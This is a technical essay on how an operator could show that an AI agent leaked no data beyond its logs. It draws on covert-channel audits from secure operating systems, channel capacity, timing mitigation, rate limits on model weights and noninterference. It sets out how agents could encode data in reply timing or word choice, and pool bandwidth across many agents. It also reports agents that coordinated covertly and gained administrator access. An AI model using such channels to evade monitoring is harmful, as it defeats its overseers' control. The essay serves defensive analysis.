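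METR's report is the most useful of these for judging d, because it estimates what was missing and repeats "cannot rule out" wherever the records were insufficient. It is less reassuring than the companies' own statements, and the companies may avoid writing this way for that reason.

A company can sometimes rule out a data leak without searching transcripts, if the agent never had access to the data. Anthropic says in its July report that its cybersecurity tests run on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data. If the separation is real, it is stronger evidence than any transcript search, but Anthropic had been equally confident that the same tests had no internet access.

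## How covert channel audits of secure operating systems were done

In the 1980s, a manufacturer that wanted a high US government security rating for an operating system had to search the system for covert channels, estimate how fast each one could carry data, and show evaluators the results. These audits are the closest precedent for what an AI agent's operator would have to do to support the claim that the agent sent out no other data, or at most b bits of it.

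### What the Orange Book required

The US Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, commonly called the Orange Book after its cover, in August 1983 and adopted them as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. The criteria graded systems in classes from D, the lowest, to A1. From class B1 upward, a system had to put security labels on data and programs, and to stop programs from reading data above their own level or writing to a lower one. This prevented a program working on secret files from saving a copy where a user with a lower clearance could read it. But these rules apply to files and other labelled objects, and a covert channel uses something unlabelled, like the disk quota in Millen's story.

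Class B2 was the first to require developers to make "a thorough search" for covert storage channels and to measure or estimate the highest rate of each one. The system had to be able to log the events involved in using a storage channel, and the documentation had to give the rates of any known channels that the log would miss. Class B3 extended the search to timing channels. Class A1 required formal (mathematical) methods in the analysis, although developers could still look for timing channels informally. It also required them to justify leaving any known channel in place.

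Class B1 did not require a search for covert channels. In *A study of covert channels in a trusted UNIX system*, DeJong (1995) looked for them in a B1 system, Sun Microsystems' Trusted Solaris 1.1, and examined whether an administrator could detect their use with the tools provided.

The Orange Book also has a short chapter on rates, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. It counts anything above 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device could display it. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, since closing them could slow the whole system. Systems were supposed to be able to audit, wherever possible, the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

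A certified system could therefore contain known leaks. A channel just under the limit of 1 bit per second could carry the payroll company's 50,000-bit salary table in about 14 hours. The Orange Book applied its limits to each channel separately and did not require developers to add up the rates, although a program can sometimes use several channels together.

The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) advised manufacturers and evaluators on meeting these requirements. It conceded that no specific policy justified the figures of 0.1 and 1 bit per second, and used two examples to show that the right limit depends on the secret. Even a channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak less than 0.2% of a collection of 10,000 satellite images in an hour, which might be tolerable. But a channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak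 a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for a key that stays in use for an eight-hour session.

### The shared resource matrix

Lampson doubted in 1973 that anyone could rigorously identify every channel. In a 1975 comment on the confinement problem, Steven Lipner proposed proving that a borrowed program could not write to storage in violation of a formal policy. Timing channels needed a separate remedy, such as letting the program see only a virtual clock that follows its own activity. But a proof about storage covers only what its developers recognise as storage, and an operating system keeps many small pieces of information that nobody thinks of as data.

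Richard Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) describes a systematic way to find covert channels. An analyst lists the operations that programs can use and the attributes of every resource they share, such as whether a file is locked. The analyst then marks a table with R where an operation reads an attribute and M where it modifies it.

Suppose a payroll program with access to salaries shares an imaginary computer with a public program. The operating system lets information pass from the public program to the payroll program but not the other way. There are three operations:

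- Print adds or cancels one of the calling program's own print jobs.
- Refresh, which the operating system runs once a minute, switches a "busy" sign on if the print queue is long and off if it is short.
- Check tells the calling program the date and whether the sign is on.

| Operation | Length of print queue | Busy sign | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print | M | | |
| Refresh | R | M | |
| Check | R (added in the next step) | R | R |

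Next, the analyst looks for indirect reads. Check doesn't read the queue directly, but it reads the sign, which Refresh sets according to the queue. Calling Check therefore reveals something about the queue, so the analyst adds an R to the cell for Check and the queue. The analyst repeats this step until there is nothing left to add, a process called taking the transitive closure.

A channel needs an attribute that one program can modify and another can read. None of the three operations changes the date, so the analyst can ignore that column. Only the operating system changes the sign, and it does so according to the queue. The analyst therefore examines Print, which modifies the queue, together with Check, which now reads it.

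Whether the pair matters depends on which programs use the two operations. If the same program uses both, it gains no new information. If the public program prints and the payroll program checks, the information moves in the permitted direction. Kemmerer's method also lets an analyst dismiss a channel that carries no useful information. If the payroll program prints and the public program checks, the analyst has found a potential covert channel. The analyst then has to work out whether a program could use it, which here depends on whether the payroll program can add enough jobs to switch the sign on.

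The sign has two states and can change once a minute, so this channel carries at most one bit a minute, or about 0.017 bits per second. Under the Orange Book's guideline, the developer could leave it open without auditing it. It could still carry the whole salary table in about 35 days. Giving each program its own queue and sign would close the channel.

The method depends heavily on the system's description. If the manual had left out Refresh, the table would have shown no connection between Print and Check, and the analyst would have had no reason to suspect one.

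### Manuals, source code and formal specifications

The National Computer Security Center reported a test of this weakness on Secure Xenix, a security-hardened version of UNIX. Analysts used the reference manuals to build a matrix for three internal variables, then compared it with an automated analysis of the source code. The matrix omitted about half the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. More than half of its entries were also missing an R or an M.

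Flow analysis works on source code or on a formal specification, which describes the system in mathematical language. The analyst gives each variable a security level, and software traces how information moves between variables, even where the code copies nothing, as when the reply "approved" depends on a salary. The software produces a formula for each flow, which the analyst uses to try to prove that the flow obeys the security rules. Any flow that the analyst can't prove obeys them might be a covert channel.

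This basic form of flow analysis misses no flow in the text it examines, but it raises many false alarms. An analysis of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, left 68 formulas that nobody could prove, and only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and 116 of them were false. One reason is that the analysis ignores the conditions under which a flow can happen. For example, the code may check a program's clearance before it reaches the line that causes the flow. Another reason is that the security level of an internal variable depends on which program is using it at the time.

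Tsai, Gligor and colleagues reduced the false alarms by applying the security rules only once they could tell which data each flow involved. Their analysis of the Secure Xenix code took two programmer-years.

Analysing a formal specification lets developers find flaws before they write the code, but they may add covert channels when they write it. The SCOMP project compared its specification with the finished code and found that much of the code had no counterpart in the specification. This included code for performance monitoring, debugging and auditing, which developers considered irrelevant to the security policy but which could still provide storage channels. An agent's monitoring software could create the same problem.

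| Method | What it finds | What it misses | What it falsely reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource matrix | Attributes that one program can change and another can read | Anything the manual or other description leaves out | Potential channels that no program could really use |
| Flow analysis of source code | Every flow in the code it covers | Channels in the hardware | Many flows that existing security checks already prevent |
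| Flow analysis of a formal specification | Flaws in the design, before anyone writes the code | Channels that appear only in the finished system | Many permitted flows, as with source code |

The strictest method, a proof of noninterference, avoided the false alarms, but in 1993 no automated tool could apply it to a system of significant size.

### Audits of Multics, Secure Xenix and the VAX kernel

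Multics was a large time-sharing system that Honeywell supported. A Multics Technical Bulletin on the coming evaluation described the system as roughly class B2, but with several problems that would leave it in class C if uncorrected. The final step of the evaluation covered covert channels and resistance to break-ins.

In the project described in *Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere, 1984), several people who knew the system's internals sat in a room and went through its mechanisms one by one. Each person suggested ways to misuse a mechanism, and the others would "tell that person how stupid the ideas are", but the ideas went on a list anyway. Researchers then checked whether each suggested channel existed, how hard it was to use, how fast it was and what could be done about it.

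The response depended on the estimated rate:

- Above 100 bits per second, developers had to remove the channel or slow it down.
- Between 10 and 100, they could also leave it in place and log attempts to use it.
- Between 1 and 10, they could simply describe it in the security administrator's manual.
- Below 1, they could ignore it.

This scheme was looser than the Orange Book's guideline, which recommended the ability to audit any channel above 0.1 bits per second where possible. Most of the channels involved exhausting a resource shared by the whole system, such as disk space. A program could tell whether another had used up the remaining space by requesting some. Developers could close such a channel by giving each program a fixed share, provided the shares didn't add up to more than the disk could hold.

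Multics received its B2 rating in 1985, according to the timeline on the Multics history website. Its covert channel search seems to have been a serious effort by the people best placed to do it. But the result depended on who took part, and by 1993 the National Computer Security Center considered ad hoc, undocumented methods unacceptable if evaluators could not repeat them on their own test cases.

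The Secure Xenix audit was more systematic, and its analysts measured the rates of individual channels. One channel used the table in which the operating system tracks open files. The table has limited space, so if one program fills it, another program can't open a file. On an IBM PS/2 Model 80, this channel could carry about 48 bits per second. Such estimates were for a system running only the sender and receiver, since other programs would slow the channel. A rate of 48 bits per second wasn't high by the guideline's standard, but it was well above what evaluators would normally accept without further measures. Developers could slow this kind of channel by delaying the error message, which would rarely affect ordinary programs because they seldom fill the table.

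A second channel, at about 0.5 bits per second, came from a UNIX rule that users can delete only empty directories. A program with a low clearance could try to delete a more highly classified directory and learn from the response whether it contained anything. Multics avoided this channel because it let users delete directories that still had files in them. Allowing this in UNIX could have broken existing programs that relied on the rule. Under the guideline, a channel this slow would be acceptable as long as the system could audit it where possible.

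Digital Equipment Corporation designed its VAX security kernel for class A1, so its engineers also had to deal with timing channels. They used fuzzy time, which reduced the machine's performance by about 5 to 6%. Redesigning the software could not remove the cause of these channels, because the programs would still share hardware. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* instead recommended a network of processors that each handle data at only one security level, which resembles giving an agent its own machine.

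### What an audit log could show

The Orange Book treated logging as a way to deal with channels that developers could not close. This worked for some of them. Loepere notes that a program rarely asks for space on a disk it has just found to be full, so a long run of failed requests in the log would look suspicious. But Multics could not usefully log page faults, which happen whenever a program needs data that is not in main memory. Programs could signal by causing many page faults, but ordinary work would have filled the log with them too.

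Shieh and Gligor (1990) argued that auditing systems designed to only minimally meet the Orange Book's requirement would miss many uses of covert storage channels. An ordinary log recorded which program had called which operation, on what object, and whether the call succeeded, but not which internal variable the operation had changed or read. One operation could affect several variables and could be used both to send and to receive, so an auditor often could not tell who had signalled to whom. Shieh and Gligor built an auditing tool for Secure Xenix that addressed these problems, and it had been running since July 1989.

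Even a log of every use of a channel would generally not show what data had left, because the sender could encrypt the data first and an auditor could not distinguish encrypted data from noise. The auditor could at best estimate how much data the channel had carried. That estimate would help an operator support a claim that at most b bits left, but it would not show whether those bits included the director's salary.

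The Orange Book also required only that the system be able to audit these channels. Administrators did not have to turn the auditing on.

### Which conditions an agent meets

A successful audit showed that developers had examined a particular description of the system and dealt with the channels they found. It could still miss channels involving anything absent from that description or from the list of shared resources. The 1993 guide also excluded channels that only administrators could use, on the grounds that administrators had easier ways to leak secrets. An audit with this exclusion would not cover an agent that gains administrator access, as OpenAI's agents did on the package server.

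The operating system audits did not require programs to be predictable, so an agent could be audited in this way even though nobody can predict what its model will do. Evaluators assumed that an application might contain a Trojan horse, hidden code that tries to leak the user's data, and examined what the operating system would let it do. In an agent audit, the model and any code it writes can take the place of that application, and evaluators would examine the system around the model, including the harness, the gateway, the host and the tools.

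The results remain valid only while that machinery stays the same. Class B2 required developers to control every change to the trusted parts of the system and to keep the documentation consistent with the code. An operator can do this for its own harness and gateway, but not for a search service or an office assistant that another company updates whenever it likes. Each new ability added to Copilot would have made an earlier audit out of date.

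The analyst also has to know the system's interfaces. Class B2 required a complete definition of how programs could interact with the trusted part of the system. For the payroll agent with two permitted replies, an analyst could list most of what an outsider can observe: the wording of the reply, whether and when it arrives, and perhaps whether the agent looked up the landlord's firm. The host's shared hardware would add more columns to the matrix. If the company gives the agent a web browser and lets it run programs, the analyst also has to list everything the agent can change and somebody else can read, on every server it can reach. That list would include the storage on OpenAI's package server that agents used to leave notes for one another.

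Larger systems take more work to analyse. The analysis of Secure Xenix took two programmer-years, and a modern Linux host is far larger. *Identifying and Dealing with Covert Channel of the Secure OS-SLinux*, by Liu, Han and Chen, reports that the Common Criteria, a later international standard, also required covert channel analysis from its level EAL5 upward, and calls this analysis the main bottleneck in developing highly secure systems. Language models may make reading code and sorting out false alarms much less work, but they can't analyse an outside company's service if the operator has no access to its code.

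The audits also relied on the system having fixed rules about where information could go. The National Computer Security Center explained that covert channels are irrelevant in a system where users decide who may see their files. A Trojan horse in such a system can use the user's permissions to give data away through ordinary requests, so it doesn't need a hidden route. Many agents also work with the permissions of the person they are helping. If the payroll agent could read every salary and send email to anyone, it could email the table out, and auditing the print queue would help its operator very little.

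## Limiting how many bits can leave

Evaluators in the 1980s let manufacturers leave a known channel open if it was slow enough. An agent's operator can similarly try to show that at most b bits leave outside the log, rather than none. The operator then needs a way to calculate how much a channel can carry, and usually a mechanism that enforces a limit on it whatever the model does.

### The capacity of a channel

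Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, defined the capacity of a noiseless channel by counting messages. Count the different messages that a sender could finish in exactly n seconds, take the base-2 logarithm of that number, and divide by n. As n grows, the result approaches the capacity, C, in bits per second. If the sender has a fixed set of symbols, can use them in any order, and needs time tᵢ to send symbol i, then

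C = log₂ x, where x is the positive solution of Σ x^(−tᵢ) = 1.

Suppose the payroll agent answers one request after another without a pause, always with the same word, but can take either one second or two over each reply. Any run of replies lasting n seconds ends with a one-second reply or a two-second reply. The number of possible runs is therefore the number lasting n − 1 seconds plus the number lasting n − 2. The counts go 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and reach 89 at ten seconds. Each count is eventually about 1.618 times the one before, and 1.618 is the solution of

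x⁻¹ + x⁻² = 1.

The capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per second. At that rate, the agent could send out the 50,000-bit salary table in about 20 hours, and the log would contain only identical replies.

To reach this rate, the agent has to use the quick reply about 62% of the time. If it used both equally often, each reply would carry one bit and take 1.5 seconds on average, or 0.67 bits per second. An auditor who assumed equal use would slightly underestimate the channel's capacity.

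Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give a more general formula that allows for noise:

C = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)] / E(T).

H(X) is the receiver's uncertainty about each symbol before it arrives, H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward, and E(T) is the average time per symbol. The maximum is over all choices of how often the sender uses each symbol. A defender can therefore lower the capacity by slowing the symbols down or by adding noise.

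### What an outsider learns about a secret

Capacity is the long-run rate that the best possible sender could achieve. Researchers in quantitative information flow instead measure how much one system's outputs reveal about one secret. The older measure, Shannon leakage, is how much seeing the output reduces the outsider's average uncertainty about the secret.

Geoffrey Smith argued in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) that this average can hide a serious risk. His example, with numbers filled in, compares two faulty programs that each hold a random 64-bit key. The first always reveals the last 9 bits. The second reveals the whole key if it is a multiple of eight, and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. By Shannon's measure, the first program is slightly worse, because it leaks 9 bits while the second leaks about 8.2 bits on average. But an attacker with a single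 guess at the key would succeed one time in eight against the second program, and only one time in 2⁵⁵ against the first.

Smith proposed measuring the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. If V is that chance before the output and V′ is the average chance afterward, the min-entropy leakage is

log₂ (V′ / V).

This gives 9 bits for the program that reveals the end of the key and 61 bits for the one that sometimes reveals all of it, which matches the danger much better.

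If an outsider can distinguish N outcomes, both measures are at most log₂ N, so an operator who only counts outcomes doesn't have to choose between the measures. By either measure, each of the payroll agent's two-valued replies carries at most one bit, and n replies carry at most n bits.

The true figure is often lower, because a reply may repeat what the outsider already knows. If two landlords charge the same rent and share their replies, they learn nothing new about the tenant from the second reply. Landlords who charge different rents could learn much more by sharing theirs. Ten requests with well-chosen rents would be enough to identify one of about a thousand possible salaries, and the company would have authorised each reply individually.

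The limit of one bit per reply covers only the wording. If the gateway sends each reply as soon as it is ready, and a landlord can time it to the nearest second over an eight-hour day, the landlord can distinguish 57,600 outcomes (2 wordings × 28,800 seconds). One reply could then carry almost 16 bits, which is more than a salary takes to encode. Holding all replies until five o'clock brings the limit back to one bit, or about 1.6 bits if the agent can also fail to reply.

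### Adding noise

A landlord can wait until five o'clock to reply, but most systems can't wait that long. Digital's engineers had to limit timing channels in a busy machine when they built the VAX security kernel. Wei-Ming Hu's *Reducing Timing Channels with Fuzzy Time* (1991) describes their method. A program on that machine could measure time by counting clock ticks or by noticing when a disk operation finished. The kernel randomized the gaps between ticks and blurred when a program learned that an operation had finished.

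Engineers can use fuzzy time without first finding every timing channel, since a receiver needs some kind of clock to use any of them. It also slowed the VAX kernel only modestly. But it lowers the rate of a leak without limiting the total. A sender can hold each signal for longer so that the receiver can average out the noise, and the leak then continues for as long as the system runs. Fuzzy time also fails if the receiver can get the time from an outside server.

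Noise can do far more harm when it interferes with ordinary work. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database that keeps copies of each record at several security levels and changes a record only if every user involved agrees. A user with access to secrets can signal to a public user by refusing a change. The system could mask the signal with random refusals, but these would also block genuine updates.

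In a model with 13 other users, if everyone refuses 10% of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.15 bits per attempt, and an honest user needs about five attempts to make one change. At a 30% refusal rate, the capacity is only about 0.005 bits per attempt, but the user needs about 210 attempts.

### The Pump

Moskowitz and Kang designed a device at the US Naval Research Laboratory to avoid this kind of drawback. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) introduced it as a way to send messages from a less secret system to a more secret one.

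The difficulty in that direction is the acknowledgement. The public system needs to know that its message arrived, but the secret system can signal by varying how long it takes to confirm. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a confidential payroll database. A public program sends it a request to calculate a week's wages, then resets the hours worked once it receives confirmation that the calculation is done. Sending the public program an immediate empty reply instead closes the channel, but the program can no longer tell whether its request arrived, and it may erase the hours before the pay has been calculated.

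The Pump stores each message in a buffer and sends the acknowledgement itself. It delivers the message to the secret system and keeps its own copy until that system confirms receipt, so the public side can rely on the acknowledgement. Before each acknowledgement, the Pump adds a random delay based on a recent average of the secret system's response times. This lets the two systems work at roughly the same pace without the buffer overflowing.

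Some information still gets back, because the average depends on what the secret system does, so Moskowitz and Kang call the Pump "quasi-secure". They report that it makes it hard to send even a very short message quickly this way, and that it reduces speed only slightly when the two systems respond at similar rates.

An operator could use a Pump to supply packages or saved web pages to an agent in an isolated environment. The Pump would leak more than the one-way hardware that Keirstead recommended to OpenAI, but the supplier would know what had arrived. It would not limit the agent's results, which have to travel the other way.

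### Predictive mitigation

*Predictive Black-Box Mitigation of Timing Channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a way to limit the total information leaked through timing. A buffer between the system and the outsider releases messages on a schedule fixed in advance, such as one every second. As long as the system keeps up, the timing reveals nothing, because the outsider could have predicted it. If no message is ready on time, the outsider learns something from the gap, and the buffer switches to a slower schedule, doubling the interval in the simplest version.

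The doubling is what keeps the total small. In a run of T seconds, the interval can double only about log₂ T times before it becomes longer than the run. Each missed deadline could have fallen at any of at most T moments, so it reveals at most log₂ T bits. The whole run therefore leaks no more than roughly

(log₂ T)² bits.

If the payroll agent's schedule starts at one reply per second, the agent can leak up to about 270 bits in a day and 620 bits in a year. An agent that could choose between one-second and two-second replies could leak up to 22 million bits in a year.

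This guarantee doesn't depend on how the system behind the buffer works, so it holds even if the model is adversarial. The model could still cause trouble by missing deadlines on purpose, but after ten misses the agent would send one reply every 17 minutes, and the operator would presumably notice.

A few hard cases can slow down an honest agent in the same way. A period without requests would also cause misses unless the gateway sent dummy replies or started the schedule when a request arrived. The operator can enforce any chosen limit on the leak, but a tighter limit means longer delays. The limit covers only timing, so the operator still has to count the bits that the wording and size of the replies can carry.

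### When the secret is short

Predictive mitigation has a capacity of zero because (log₂ T)² grows more slowly than T, so the average leak per second approaches zero over time. An operator who reported only that figure would badly mislead readers, because the 270 bits allowed on the first day are enough to leak a 256-bit cryptographic key.

Moskowitz and Kang raised this problem in 1994 with an even simpler channel. The sender can transmit one bit in the first tick of a clock, another in the next two ticks, another in the next four, and so on, with each bit taking twice as long as the last. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity is

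lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0.

Although this channel has zero capacity, the sender can transmit any four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. If a tick lasts one second, ten bits take about 17 minutes, and those ten bits could be an employee's salary. A channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterward also has zero capacity.

Capacity describes very long messages, so Moskowitz and Kang wanted designers to set a second limit, which they called the small message criterion. It states what a system may tolerate in terms of three quantities:

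- the length of the message in bits,
- the time the sender needs to transmit it,
- how accurately it arrives.

The accuracy matters because a damaged message can still be useful. Suppose a rival wants to know whether the payroll company's director earns more than the rival is offering, and thinks both answers are equally likely. A channel that gives the right answer 75% of the time carries only 0.19 bits by Shannon's measure. By Smith's measure it leaks 0.58 bits, because the rival's chance of guessing correctly has risen from a half to three quarters, which might well be enough to act on.

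Moskowitz and Kang did not set numbers for the criterion, and they expected designers to tighten it for more sensitive data. The payroll company might tolerate leaking 1% of the salary table over a year. If it can't tolerate even a good guess about the director's salary, no limit above zero is strict enough, and it is sensible to keep that record away from the agent.

### Rate limits on model weights

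The objection is much weaker for a secret that is useful only in bulk, and a large model's weights are an unusually good example. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced security measures called ASL-3 to protect the weights against theft. Anthropic said these included preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the environments that held the weights. In its fuller report, Anthropic described the limits as more experimental than its other new controls, which mostly followed established practice.

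The idea is to make theft take so long that somebody notices. The table applies two illustrative limits to secrets of different sizes.

| What leaves | At 1 megabyte per second | At 10 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| One terabyte of model weights | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| A one-megabyte report | 1 second | 100 seconds |
| The salary table (50,000 bits) | 6 milliseconds | 0.6 seconds |
| A 32-byte cryptographic key | 0.03 milliseconds | 3 milliseconds |

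Whether 11.6 days is long enough depends on how quickly the company would detect a theft. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in about ten weeks after the first message on its agents' message board. In that time, about 6 terabytes could leave at the faster rate, but only 60 gigabytes at the slower one. An attacker might settle for a compressed copy of the weights, so an operator should do this calculation for the smallest copy worth stealing.

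The limit also can't be lower than the traffic the company needs. A group of servers that sends customers 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, uses 40 kilobytes per second. If an attacker could replace all that text with weights, sending out a terabyte would take about 290 days.

Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, which should make this kind of substitution harder. It would not stop a model from choosing words that carry a message, because those words would still come from the right weights.

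Anthropic still uses the limits. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed them first among ten notable controls and said they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Neither that description nor the 2025 announcement gives the rate, so outsiders can't do the calculation for Anthropic's models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's reading of the next report, found the limits still on the list. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six.

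Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists weight security among the measures that could block harm from its own misaligned models. That is harder than the company's original goal, since ASL-3 does not aim to stop nation-state attackers or insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. A capable agent working inside those systems could have similar access and might try to change the limit on outbound data before sending anything.

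Anthropic suggested in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep the weights on isolated networks, and described the rate limits as a step in that direction. In May 2026 it doubted that isolation would be feasible within the next one to two years. By 19 October it was more optimistic, reporting that it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and that it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon (Anthropic, 2026).

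Even a strict rate limit on the weights gives almost no protection to small secrets in the same environment. At 10 kilobytes per second, a stolen key would leave in 3 milliseconds, long before any monitor noticed unusual traffic. Anthropic found that setting the limits also helped it detect and respond to leaks of secrets of any size, because it had to work out how data was leaving its systems.

### What a limit has to cover

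An operator who limits one route still knows little about the total flow without counting the other routes. *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis* (Browne, 1994) criticises the usual practice of studying channels one at a time. Browne calls a set of channels complete only if together they can produce the largest covert flow that the system allows.

The payroll agent shows the difference on a small scale. The choice between a one-second and a two-second reply carries up to 0.69 bits per second if the word never changes. If the agent can also choose between "approved" and "refused", it has two symbols that take one second and two that take two. The equation becomes

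2x⁻¹ + 2x⁻² = 1,

and the capacity rises to about 1.45 bits per second. An operator who had analysed only the timing would have set the limit at less than half the true figure. Browne's definition makes clear what a complete analysis would have to achieve, but the operator still has to find the routes.

Senders can also pool their allowances. At ten kilobytes per second, one agent would take about 3.2 years to send a terabyte. METR found about 1,200 agents using the message board in the Hugging Face incident. If each had its own allowance and they divided the work, they could send 12 megabytes per second together and finish in about 23 hours. The operator therefore has to apply the limit to the total data leaving the environment, however many agents, accounts or machines send it.

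The limit must also cover the total that leaves for as long as the secret matters. An allowance of 100 bits a day protects nearly all of the salary table on any one day, but if salaries stay the same for a year, it adds up to 36,500 bits, or almost three quarters of the table.

Restarting a mechanism can have the same effect. Predictive mitigation allows about 620 bits in a year of continuous running. If the company restarted the agent every morning with a fresh one-second schedule, the limit would be about 270 bits a day, or 98,000 bits over the year, which is nearly twice the size of the table.

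For passwords and keys, the operator can instead replace the secret more often. A channel that leaks 0.002 bits per second would need about 36 hours to carry a 256-bit key. If the company replaces the key every hour, an attacker gets about 7 bits of each key before it stops working. Salaries are harder to protect this way because the company can't change them every hour.

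## Information flow control and the limits of a single log

A limit on bits treats all data alike. If the payroll agent can leak 100 bits a day, those bits may come from the office lunch menu or from the director's salary record. With information flow control, the operator instead labels confidential data, and the system lets the data move only where its label permits. An agent could then send out any amount of public data but no salaries. The theory behind these labels also shows that a log can establish less about a leak than one might expect.

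### Labels and how they combine

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gives every place that can hold information a label, whether it is a file, a user or a single variable in a program. A → B means that information labelled A may move to a place labelled B. A ⊕ B is the label for anything computed from both A and B. If a program calculates a value from a and b and stores it in c, the rule is

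label(a) ⊕ label(b) → label(c).

Suppose the payroll company uses sets of tags as labels. A salary has the tag "pay", a sick note has the tag "health", and the office address has no tags. Data may move only to a place that has all of its tags. If the agent writes a summary from a salary and a sick note, the summary gets both tags, and only someone cleared for both may read it.

These labels form a lattice. Any two labels have a least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both, so combined data never gets a stricter label than it needs. The arrow is also transitive, meaning that if A → B and B → C, then A → C. A series of permitted steps therefore can't produce a forbidden flow, so software can check each step separately. Ordinary permissions lack this property, which is why a nightly backup could carry the agent's notes out of the company.

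Denning's model covers only operations that transfer information from one place to another. It leaves out covert channels such as the load on the machine.

### Explicit and implicit flows

This four-line program does the payroll agent's basic job:

```
copy := salary
reply := "refused"
if salary ≥ 45000 then
    reply := "approved"
```

The first line causes an explicit flow, because it copies the salary directly. The last two lines never copy the salary, but they cause an implicit flow from it to the reply, because the salary determines whether the last line runs. If the salary is 30,000, the last line doesn't run, and a landlord who reads "refused" still learns that the salary is below 45,000.

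Implicit flows make labels hard to maintain while a program runs. Suppose the system gives each variable the label of whatever determined its latest value. If the salary is high, the reply picks up the "pay" tag on the last line. If the salary is low, that line does nothing, so the reply keeps the public label it got on the second line. A gateway that blocks everything tagged "pay" would let "refused" through and stop "approved", so the landlord could tell the two cases apart. Denning discusses a similar program, proposed by J. S. Fenton, that ends with a confidential value in a variable still labelled public.

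Fenton's own design avoids the problem if the reply has a fixed public label. The machine skips any instruction that would write to a public variable under a confidential condition, so the reply is always "refused". Fenton proved this secure, but the answer would be useless to a landlord.

### Noninterference

Rules about labels are a means to an end, and Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the end itself. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Write w for any sequence of commands, and purge(w) for the same sequence without the first group's commands. For every w and every user u in the second group, noninterference requires

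output(w, u) = output(purge(w), u).

Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, describe the usual way of showing this, which is to compare two runs that differ only in the secret, as in Cohen's test, and require that the outsider sees the same thing in both. Here is the comparison for the payroll agent that looks up a landlord's firm only when it is about to approve:

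| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Salary (secret) | 61,000 | 30,000 |
| Salary that the rent requires | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Lookup in the company register | Yes | No |
| Reply | "approved" | "refused" |

The agent fails the noninterference test twice. The company could remove the first difference by looking up every firm, but the agent's purpose is to produce the second. Both differences count equally as violations. The agent would pass if somebody asked only for the office's opening hours, as long as nothing else visible about the reply varied with the salaries.

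What counts as visible depends on what the analyst includes. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their output function covered everything the system tells a user. They did not try to describe other ways of learning something, and they excluded deductions from authorised information. A program that is secure on an abstract computer can still leak information when it runs on a real one. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a smart card, which draws its power from a terminal that may belong to an attacker.

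### Why one log can't establish it

Some policies apply to each run separately, so an investigator with a complete log of a run can check whether that run complied. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system must not write to the network after reading a file. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was a check of this type, because a single transcript can show that an agent used the internet.

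Noninterference is a policy about whole sets of runs rather than single runs, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system would have done in others. Clarkson and Schneider call such policies hyperproperties.

Suppose every reply from the payroll company includes a reference digit, 0 or 1. In system A, the digit comes from a fair coin toss. In system B, it is 1 if the director earns more than a rival's offer and 0 otherwise.

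| Does the director earn more? | Digit in system A | Digit in system B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| No | 0 or 1 | 0 |

The director does earn more, and today's log entry is "approved, reference 1", which either system could have produced. The rival learns nothing about the director from system A but gets a complete answer to their question from system B. A more detailed log doesn't help, even if it includes the director's salary, because both systems can produce a run with a high salary and the digit 1.

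The difficulty applies to any method that judges runs one by one. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) proves this with an argument much like this one. Suppose a list of acceptable runs existed, and a system counted as secure exactly when all its runs were on the list. System A is secure, so its four possible runs must be on the list. Both of system B's runs are among those four, so B would count as secure too. But B leaks, so no such list can exist.

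An investigator might discover the leak by reading the code that chooses the digit. The evidence would then come from the code, which covers every run, and not from the log. If a language model chooses the digit, the investigator has no short piece of code to read.

Collecting more logs from normal operation may not help either. The director's salary rarely changes, so system B and a harmless system that always prints 1 would both print 1 every day. To tell them apart, the operator has to run the agent again with a different salary and compare the outputs. If the system is deterministic, a single pair of runs can expose a leak. Matching outputs are weaker evidence that there is no leak, however many pairs are tested, because 5,000 employees with a thousand possible salaries each allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ different salary tables.

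Random behaviour makes the comparison harder, because two runs with the same salaries may differ. Some definitions of security for such systems depend only on which outputs are possible, and Clarkson and Schneider prove that under these definitions no finite set of logs can even reveal a leak. If the digit is 1 in a hundred runs with a high salary, the system might still have been able to print 0. A tester who compares probabilities instead can treat a hundred 1s as strong evidence, but not proof.

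### No general test for leaks

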